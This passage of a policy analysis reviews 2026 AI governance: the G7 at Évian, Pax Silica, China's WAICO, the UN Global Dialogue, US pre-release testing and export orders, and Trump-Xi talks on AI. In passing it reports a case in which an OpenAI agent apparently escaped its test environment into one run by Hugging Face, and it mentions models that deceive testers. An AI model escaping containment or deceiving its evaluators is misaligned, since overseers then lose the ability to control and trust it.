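| G7 leaders, Évian, 15–17 June | The same, with guest countries and AI executives | Yes, mainly cybersecurity | To discuss the risks further and share information |
| Pax Silica, Washington, 25–26 June | The United States and its supply-chain partners | Not prominently | A "pro-growth" approach to AI |
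| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | Delegations from 163 countries | Yes, under one of four themes | Nothing specific |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, 17–20 July | China and its partners | Security was one of eight areas in a Chinese plan | To found a new organisation |
| BRICS leaders, India, September | Large emerging economies | Yes, in general terms | A general call for safety, with no limits on developers |

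### The G7 in Paris and Évian

The G7 digital ministers' declaration is the most explicit of these texts on severe risk (G7, 2026). In it, the ministers recognised that people might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They also planned talks on making AI risk assessment methods easier to compare, with help from the OECD and the international network of government testing bodies.

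This plan is modest, but the New Delhi Declaration has nothing like it. Every G7 country endorsed both texts, so the United States evidently could accept a sentence about biological misuse in a group of seven. However, the ministers did not mention loss of control, called their subject "secure AI", and used the words "safe" and "safety" only when discussing children online.

G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, in the French Alps, less than three weeks later. On the last day they had lunch with more than a dozen heads of AI companies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, though it did not think the government's concern justified this, according to an Associated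 Press report in Newsday (2026).

The order changed what the leaders talked about. In New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios had dismissed "speculative risks", but in June his government treated two commercial models as too dangerous for foreigners. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He asked the United States not to keep the best models to itself.

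Leaders therefore spent much of their effort on access. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, mainly to defend against cyberattacks, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Diplomats told The National that the talks were "delicate and evolving". Such a scheme could help a bank or power company find flaws in its software before an attacker did, but it would not give the partners any say in how developers build or test the models.

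At the lunch, Sam Altman made a broader proposal for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, impartially analyze capabilities and risks, and help countries cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). In New Delhi, he had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum he proposed in June would have no inspectors, so governments could set it up more easily, but it would have less power over companies like OpenAI.

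The leaders did not adopt the idea. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they cited the rapid progress of frontier models and asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate". Both requests are in one paragraph of a text mostly about trade, energy and economic imbalances. Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the leaders' texts also left out the Hiroshima reporting framework, which G7 ministers had just praised.

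Observers disagreed about the value of the G7's digital commitments. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, thought their substance made up for their small number. He quoted an agreement on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models, but did not identify the document, and those words are not in the growth statement. Chatham House was more critical in *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). It argued that France built the agenda around what the United States would discuss, which ruled out broad governance of digital technology, and that leaders did not address the need for stronger public guardrails on AI.

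The published text supports the second view. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, told the Associated Press that several proposals for cooperation had come up at the lunch. "I think the consensus was we need something," he said.

France also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, and let them choose which of the summit's nine declarations to support. All five backed the one on protecting children online. Only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea backed the growth statement, which contains the passage on frontier AI. India and Brazil may have objected to its many paragraphs on trade, so their absence is weak evidence of their views on AI.

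### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China each recruited countries to its own group during the summer. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, and India joined during the New Delhi summit. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a meeting in Washington in late June, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues.

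At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. India and the United States had signed a statement with almost the same name in February, also in favour of growth and against heavy regulation. Washington seems to have used the February statement as a model for a larger group.

In July, the State Department invited bids for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The projects are meant to build a system that speeds up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports. They don't address severe risk, but the group had already felt one consequence of frontier risk. After the order to Anthropic, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

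Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at the following year's conference. Chinese officials presented it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability and narrow the "intelligence gap".

This is close to what India offered in New Delhi. China's state planning commission published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries, much like India's Global AI Impact Commons. The commission's action plan for cooperation covered eight areas, one of which was security governance.

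Participants in an off-the-record discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were unimpressed with WAICO, which they thought was more about appearances than commitments. They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. The shortage of African members is a particular weakness for an organisation meant to help developing countries. The participants thought China had done more for such countries by releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, than through diplomacy.

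China does pay attention to severe risk. The same participants pointed out that Chinese AI law includes misuse, malfunction and systemic risk as categories. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. China could therefore bring frontier risk into WAICO later, but it did not use the subject to promote the group in Shanghai. WAICO would also be little help to a country worried about a dangerous American model, because the United States is not a member. Pax Silica has the same limitation with Chinese models, because it does not include China.

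### The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was open to all 193 member states. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, and more than 60 ministers took part. Tanner and colleagues wrote that all 193 states sat at the same table, which seems to describe who was invited more than who attended.

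António Guterres listed safety first among four priorities in his opening speech, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The UN's scientific panel presented its warnings on the same day. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was also one of the programme's four themes. The United Nations combined it with "interoperability", which means making different countries' rules work together. The recording of the session on this theme, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, runs for nearly three hours.

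The dialogue gave safety more attention than the leaders' day in New Delhi had, but governments used it for different purposes. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, warned against a race to the bottom and wanted an independent scientific baseline.

Governments did not negotiate a declaration. Instead, the dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. They saw governments converging in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out in short form:

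- AI has great promise for sustainable development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights need protection throughout the life of an AI system, and children need it especially.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safety was one of the four themes but not one of the four areas of convergence. The short version does not mention frontier models, testing before release or loss of control. Child protection did better, as it had in Évian. Few governments object to protecting children, and many can act through existing laws on online services, but they have no comparable starting point for dealing with a model that deceives its testers.

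Tech Policy Press had published a warning that without clear workstreams and a reporting cycle, the dialogue could end up "widely attended, diplomatically discussed and generally ignored in substance". It is too early to say whether this has happened, because the first session was partly a test of the format. A second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. By November, new co-chairs were preparing a roadmap. The centre recommended in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the co-chairs use the scientific panel's work to structure the talks.

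The Council on Foreign Relations considered the UN's follow-up process an advantage over the national summits, whose pledges have had uneven effects. The summaries from Geneva and New York will feed into talks between governments, which will then inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the dialogue. But the council expected the review between October 2027 and August 2028, so any agreement on frontier models would have to wait a long time. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

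The New Delhi summit did little to help this process. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) calls it striking that the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither the dialogue nor the scientific panel, since the UN had designed both to be central to AI governance. India later partly made up for this omission by sending a minister to Geneva.

### India at the UN and BRICS

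That minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, committed India to AI that is "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He also wanted governments to preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, and claimed that the New Delhi summit reflected these principles. The summit's declaration mentions neither human oversight nor human rights.

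India hosted the BRICS leaders in September. They called for access to AI and, in general terms, for AI safety. The United States is not a member of BRICS, so India did not have to find wording that the US government would accept.

In February, India supported an American statement against a "paralysis of fear", and later in the year it supported two calls for safe AI. Chatham House had expected India to need a "careful balancing act" in 2026, because it would be dealing with both great powers while trying to lead the Global South. *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026) similarly describes India promoting access and inclusion while deepening its strategic supply-chain partnerships.

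The demand for capacity stayed the same. Singh told the UN that developing countries had to close their capacity gaps before they could take a meaningful part in AI governance. Based on this record, India would probably accept a text on frontier risk that others had negotiated, but would be unlikely to start the negotiation itself.

### Do large summits work?

During the New Delhi summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argued that the event was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. Safety had once defined the summits, but more countries, companies and topics competed for attention at each one. The paper still considered large summits worth holding, since decision-makers met people who build AI and useful conversations took place. But it argued that policy solutions would have to come from smaller meetings of experts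 or neighbouring countries.

The proposal was to develop and test ideas in those meetings, then take them to a large summit once they had gained trust. Chatham House cited work already under way, including technical standards for AI safety and attempts to agree on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as helping with bioterrorism. It suggested Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland as sponsors. Singapore had already brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. Scientists can often agree on research priorities when their governments cannot, because doing so doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

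The Center on International Cooperation identified the corresponding problem at the UN, where including every country makes the forum legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. A single government can often get a phrase removed by objecting to it, and drafters may leave out phrases they expect a government to oppose, so the final text tends to contain only what every government will accept.

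A small group avoids this, but its agreements do not bind the countries it leaves out. The G7 ministers could name biological and chemical misuse, but China did not take part, and Chinese companies make many of the best open models. If the G7 agreed on tests that models must pass before release, a Chinese developer could still publish one that had not passed, and people in G7 countries could download it. Countries outside the group would also have no say in rules that affect them. Chatham House warned that small meetings could reproduce the inequalities of power that hold back large ones.

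The record of these forums partly supports Chatham House's argument, but the US position seems to have mattered more than a forum's size. Évian was small, yet its leaders agreed only to further discussion. In Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU had backed detailed language on weapons, loss of control and risk thresholds. The US government of the time supported that work, while the one at Évian did not want to discuss broad rules.

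Chatham House accepted this point in its February article, which called any global agreement without both Washington and Beijing a "non-starter". That is a problem for its own proposal, because even a well-tested idea from a small expert meeting would still need American and Chinese support. The article's more modest recommendation is easier to defend: small groups should prepare crisis plans now, so that governments have something ready if an AI disaster changes their minds.

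Other countries could also act without the two powers. Chatham House's analysis of Évian suggested that the other six G7 members and their guests could have published separate declarations without asking the United States to sign. It also proposed a permanent alliance of market economies, built on trade ties between the EU and the members of a large Pacific trade agreement. The alliance could set conditions for selling AI in its markets, which companies would find hard to ignore. But it would have little power over models that companies train and use inside the United States or China, where almost all of the largest computing clusters are.

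### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland has to decide what a large summit should do next. Singh and colleagues thought India had given the series a new direction that "will be difficult to walk back", because New Delhi had added a different set of priorities, above all how to stop governance from entrenching the power of those who already control AI. They are not neutral, since their think tank, Carnegie India, was a knowledge partner for one of the summit's working groups. But nothing in 2026 contradicts them. The UN co-chairs, the G7's digital ministers and China all gave AI access or adoption a prominent place.

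Swiss officials have not tried to reverse this shift either. In July, Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, said that responsible innovation and technological progress "reinforce one another". ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador to India gave the Geneva summit's two priorities as prosperity, followed by fostering AI's "safe use". Safety would nominally be one of two priorities in Geneva, compared with one of seven subjects in New Delhi.

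However, "safe use" may not cover much frontier risk. The phrase suits a hospital checking a diagnostic tool better than a developer deciding whether to release a model. It could cover misuse by terrorists, but a model escaping human control is a problem with how developers build and test it, and the model could cause damage before any customer had used it.

Later statements have been closer to India's priorities. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, visited New Delhi in October and promised "continuity between the two summits and beyond", according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). He planned to build on India's work for the Global South through the International Computation and AI Network, which aims to spread the benefits of AI research more evenly. He also said Switzerland was still refining the summit's themes. A visiting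 president has reasons to praise his host, so his promise of continuity may be weak evidence of the summit's direction.

In early December, the Indian and Swiss governments held an official pre-summit event in Bengaluru. The subject was "public, inclusive and trustworthy" AI infrastructure, and participants discussed AI for science, shared data, computing power and energy use in data centres, according to IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026). An Indian official presented the country's "techno-legal" approach, according to Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026). Neither report mentions frontier risk. This was only one event, and Switzerland may take up severe risk at others, but so far the preparations look more like those for the New Delhi summit than those for Bletchley Park.

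Officials are talking about safety again, but they are not yet demanding it of frontier developers. The G7 has handed much of the subject to finance ministries, central banks and cyber experts under the name of security. They are well placed to deal with an AI-assisted attack on a bank, but loss of control is not clearly part of any of their jobs.

Singh and colleagues made two suggestions for Switzerland that would go further. The first was to define what "security" and "trustworthiness" require in practice, so that governments could check compliance. The second was to open talks on an institution like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together, to audit AI models independently. Developing countries and startups could then use evaluations they could not afford on their own. Singh and colleagues saw little interest among the leading AI powers in a global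 watchdog, and a shared laboratory would require less of governments than inspections would. It would still need access to the models, which foreigners can lose quickly, as the US order to Anthropic in June showed.

Switzerland could draw on work at the UN and the G7 if it wants to put frontier risk on the leaders' agenda. The UN's second dialogue ends seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027. The G7's talks on comparing risk assessments were due to start under the French presidency, which passes to the United States at the end of December 2026. The Swiss organisers could ask for a report on those talks and open the discussion to countries outside the G7.

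## US-China talks, government testing and the summit's influence

Within months of the New Delhi summit, a commercial product brought frontier AI risk back to the attention of national leaders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. By June the US government was deciding who could use such models, and by late November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI at three meetings, none of which was an AI summit.

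### Testing models before release

The United States kept testing frontier models even while its officials criticised talk of AI safety abroad. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does this testing within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

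Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Testing, the most practical idea from Bletchley Park, therefore continued through a change of government and two summits where it received little attention. There is less evidence of the plan to share results with countries where people would use the models. NIST did not mention foreign governments when it announced the agreements, though it did mention "international AI competition".

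On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom they select with officials. Trump also wrote that this part of the order does not authorise a licensing requirement. In *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter called the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI.

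The summits had never produced a government threshold for dangerous capabilities, although ministers in Seoul had planned to work on one. The American threshold covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The threshold is also secret, and a developer whose model crosses it has no duty to do anything. Tanner and colleagues noted that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. They could not tell whether the scheme would connect with CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

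An earlier, tougher draft gave the government 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The White House settled for less than its officials had drafted, even after Mythos.

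### From voluntary access to government approval

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

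*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the same argument about licensing in June, before the progressive Center for American Progress did. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the approach a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. "Licensing" is legally too strong a word for OpenAI's case, since the company agreed to a request and the consequences of refusing are unknown. Still, OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree, because it had just watched a competitor lose its customers overnight.

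The Center for American Progress accepted that a government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, but objected that the president was doing this in secret and without clear authority from Congress. It also noted that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Outsiders therefore cannot be sure how much the export controls were due to the danger of the models and how much to the dispute with Anthropic. That includes foreign governments, many of which depend on these models.

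The administration finished its voluntary framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, little would remain of the Bletchley Park testing plan outside the United States, because American companies build most frontier models.

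### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They put less in writing at the third meeting than at the second.

| Meeting | In published texts | In spoken remarks only | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI | Trump said that they had talked about guardrails | Agenda and date |
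| Washington, September | Both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Xi said that AI must develop under human control | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control" | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary of human involvement in military decisions | What the guardrails are |

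A Chinese spokesperson confirmed the May agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but the White House did not formally announce it at the time. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* therefore relied on informal remarks for the American side. When asked on Fox News about guardrails, Trump replied, "We talked about it."

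Expectations for the September talks were modest. In July, a source quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is. Both countries had already endorsed a definition at Bletchley Park, and the Center for American Progress still uses almost the same wording, but officials deciding which systems to report would need a more exact definition.

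In September the White House and China's State Council announced in almost identical sentences that the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences. The main difference was that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China wrote "AI".

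The channel is the most concrete result of the three meetings, and some people compared it to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentioned a possible test case, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The US might regard such an event as a private matter between two companies even if China wanted a call within the hour.

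The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint". Translation may explain the difference, but nobody can confirm this without an agreed text. The US government had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting.

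The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that a human approves every strike, or that a human approves a list of targets a month earlier.

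Xi and President Joe Biden made an earlier, more exact promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, if it holds. It would also cover military uses of AI, which the AI summits had left out. Governments in Paris expressly limited their statement to civil uses.

Ryan Hass, a former White House official who works on China at Brookings, called the Biden administration's only official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. After seven years of unofficial meetings with Chinese experts, his colleague R. David Edelman thought both countries feared terrorists or other groups using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and he saw this shared fear as a natural place to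 start talks.

CISS complained, however, that Beijing had not publicly set out its own aims, which left the United States to propose much of the agenda. Trump's commitment is also uncertain. He had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a report on the September visit. By November the two governments had agreed to talk and to set up a way to call each other, which is more than they had in February but much less than the Seoul ministers had planned.

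The US-China talks did not require the United States to drop its opposition to global governance of AI, because an agreement between two governments is not global governance. Such an agreement also leaves out India and nearly every other country that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

### Calls to pace development

Some of the pressure came from AI companies' own employees. More than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the growing use of AI systems to build the next generation of AI.

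In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Amodei detailed his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

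Participants at Bletchley Park had raised similar ideas in 2023, such as government testing of models during training. Three years later, the head of a frontier AI company was taking such proposals to American lawmakers.

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones. But the criticism doesn't apply well to the waiting period, which would mostly slow the leading companies, including Amodei's own.

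Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all been in New Delhi in February. IAPS recorded that Hassabis said there that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years, a shorter estimate than he had given a year before. Yet the executives made no joint offer on severe risk there. Changes in the models and incidents involving them probably changed the executives' minds by September, since no other AI summit had taken place in between.

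### New names for the safety institutes

Governments had begun to drop the word "safety" well before New Delhi. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

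The two governments gave quite different reasons. Britain was narrowing its institute's work to something close to frontier risk and Lutnick was distancing the US body from regulation, though both bodies kept testing models.

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The stated reason was its technical focus, and the new name does describe the members' work more exactly. The old name had also become awkward because neither the British nor the American member was still called a safety institute. American preferences probably played a part, but this is an inference from the order of the changes. The network and its British and American members all had their new names before the New Delhi summit opened. India was not one of the network's ten founding members.

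### Three explanations for the shift

The summits may have moved away from safety because each host chose its own subjects, because the United States changed its policy after Trump took office in January 2025, or because the series grew to include many states with other priorities. Each explanation implies a different order of events.

| Explanation | When safety should fade | Events that fit | Events that do not |
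|---|---|---|---|
| Host's choice | When a new host starts planning | France chose the title "AI Action Summit" in 2024, and India had its main themes by June 2025 | The institutes and their network changed their names without any summit host deciding it |
| US policy | After January 2025 | The new names, and the loss of "safe" from the New Delhi text | The agenda had begun to widen in Seoul in May 2024 |
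| Growth of the series | As more states join | Supporters rose from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi | Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria were already among the 28 |

The hosts' choices best explain why new subjects pushed frontier risk down the agenda. France had picked "action" as its theme while Biden was still president, so Trump's policies cannot have been the original reason for the shift. India then made safety one of its seven subject areas. But India's preferences do not explain the declaration's wording very well, because Indian officials spoke freely of safety and had little reason of their own to remove the word.

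American policy explains the wording better. The US government took "safety" out of its institute's name in June 2025, and eight months later it endorsed a declaration without the word. This explanation fits Paris less well, because the United States refused to sign the Paris text even though it no longer contained "frontier" and barely mentioned risk. If France made those cuts to please Washington, they failed. European leaders, including Macron, also had their own reasons for wanting lighter regulation, and Tanner and colleagues report that the EU later delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

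Growth is the weakest of the three explanations for the shift away from safety, because states with urgent development needs had already backed the more detailed safety texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul. Drafters may have anticipated what a large group would accept, and IAPS found that much of the declaration's language came from past UN resolutions, which many states had already approved. But the UN resolution that leaders welcomed in Seoul includes the word "safe", so borrowing from the UN would not have required drafters to omit it.

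The most plausible account combines two of these. Hosts, starting with France, moved the summits towards investment and development, and American policy then made it harder to keep safety language in a text that the United States was supposed to sign. Growth probably did more to add development to the agenda than to remove risk from it.

The New Delhi summit cannot have caused name changes that came before it, and Trump's presidency cannot have caused France to choose its summit's title in 2024. It is much harder to use dates to separate the effects of changes that happened together. In the nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, the host and the American president changed and the number of supporters roughly doubled. No two of the four summits differ in only one of these respects. Governments also act on what they expect, so French officials could have adjusted their plans after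 the US election in November 2024, before any American policy had changed. A list of events would not show this.

Drafting records would help more, especially if they included each government's comments. The 2027 Geneva summit will be a less clear test, because Switzerland will be the new host and American policy on frontier models has already changed again. If frontier risk returns to the text there, either change could explain it.

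### A lost year?

Critics of the New Delhi agenda can point to a delay on risk thresholds. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit produced the threshold proposals that ministers in Seoul had wanted, and the next summit is in June 2027, 16 months after New Delhi. If AI agents keep improving at the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, by then they will handle software tasks roughly 5 to 16 times as long as they could during the New Delhi summit. France is partly responsible for the delay, however, because the Seoul deadline had passed a year before India's summit began.

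The usual reply is that no such agreement was available, since in February 2026 the United States would not even support the International AI Safety Report. This is convincing for any agreement that needed an American signature. The G7's digital ministers did plan talks on comparing risk assessments in May, with American support, but Mythos had already changed attitudes in Washington, so their success is weak evidence of what India could have obtained three months earlier.

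The reply is less convincing about preparation. Governments that wanted common thresholds could have worked on a draft without the United States, just as 58 countries endorsed the Paris statement without it. Even without a signed agreement in New Delhi, officials would have had a proposal to take up when circumstances changed a few weeks later.

There is no sign that the New Delhi summit influenced what followed in either direction. Trump's order dealt with cyberattacks and did not refer to any summit, CAISI's testing agreements built on agreements from 2024, and the talks with China came from meetings between the two leaders. A stronger declaration from India would probably not have stopped the Commerce Department from acting alone in June, or persuaded the White House to publish its framework.

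In September the United States and China created a channel for AI incidents without making clear what counts as an incident. The Seoul ministers had set themselves a similar question, about when a model's risks count as severe, but two summits had passed without anyone drafting an answer. A draft might have helped by giving American and Chinese officials a text to argue over, though China had not signed the Seoul statement and either government could have ignored a definition written by others.
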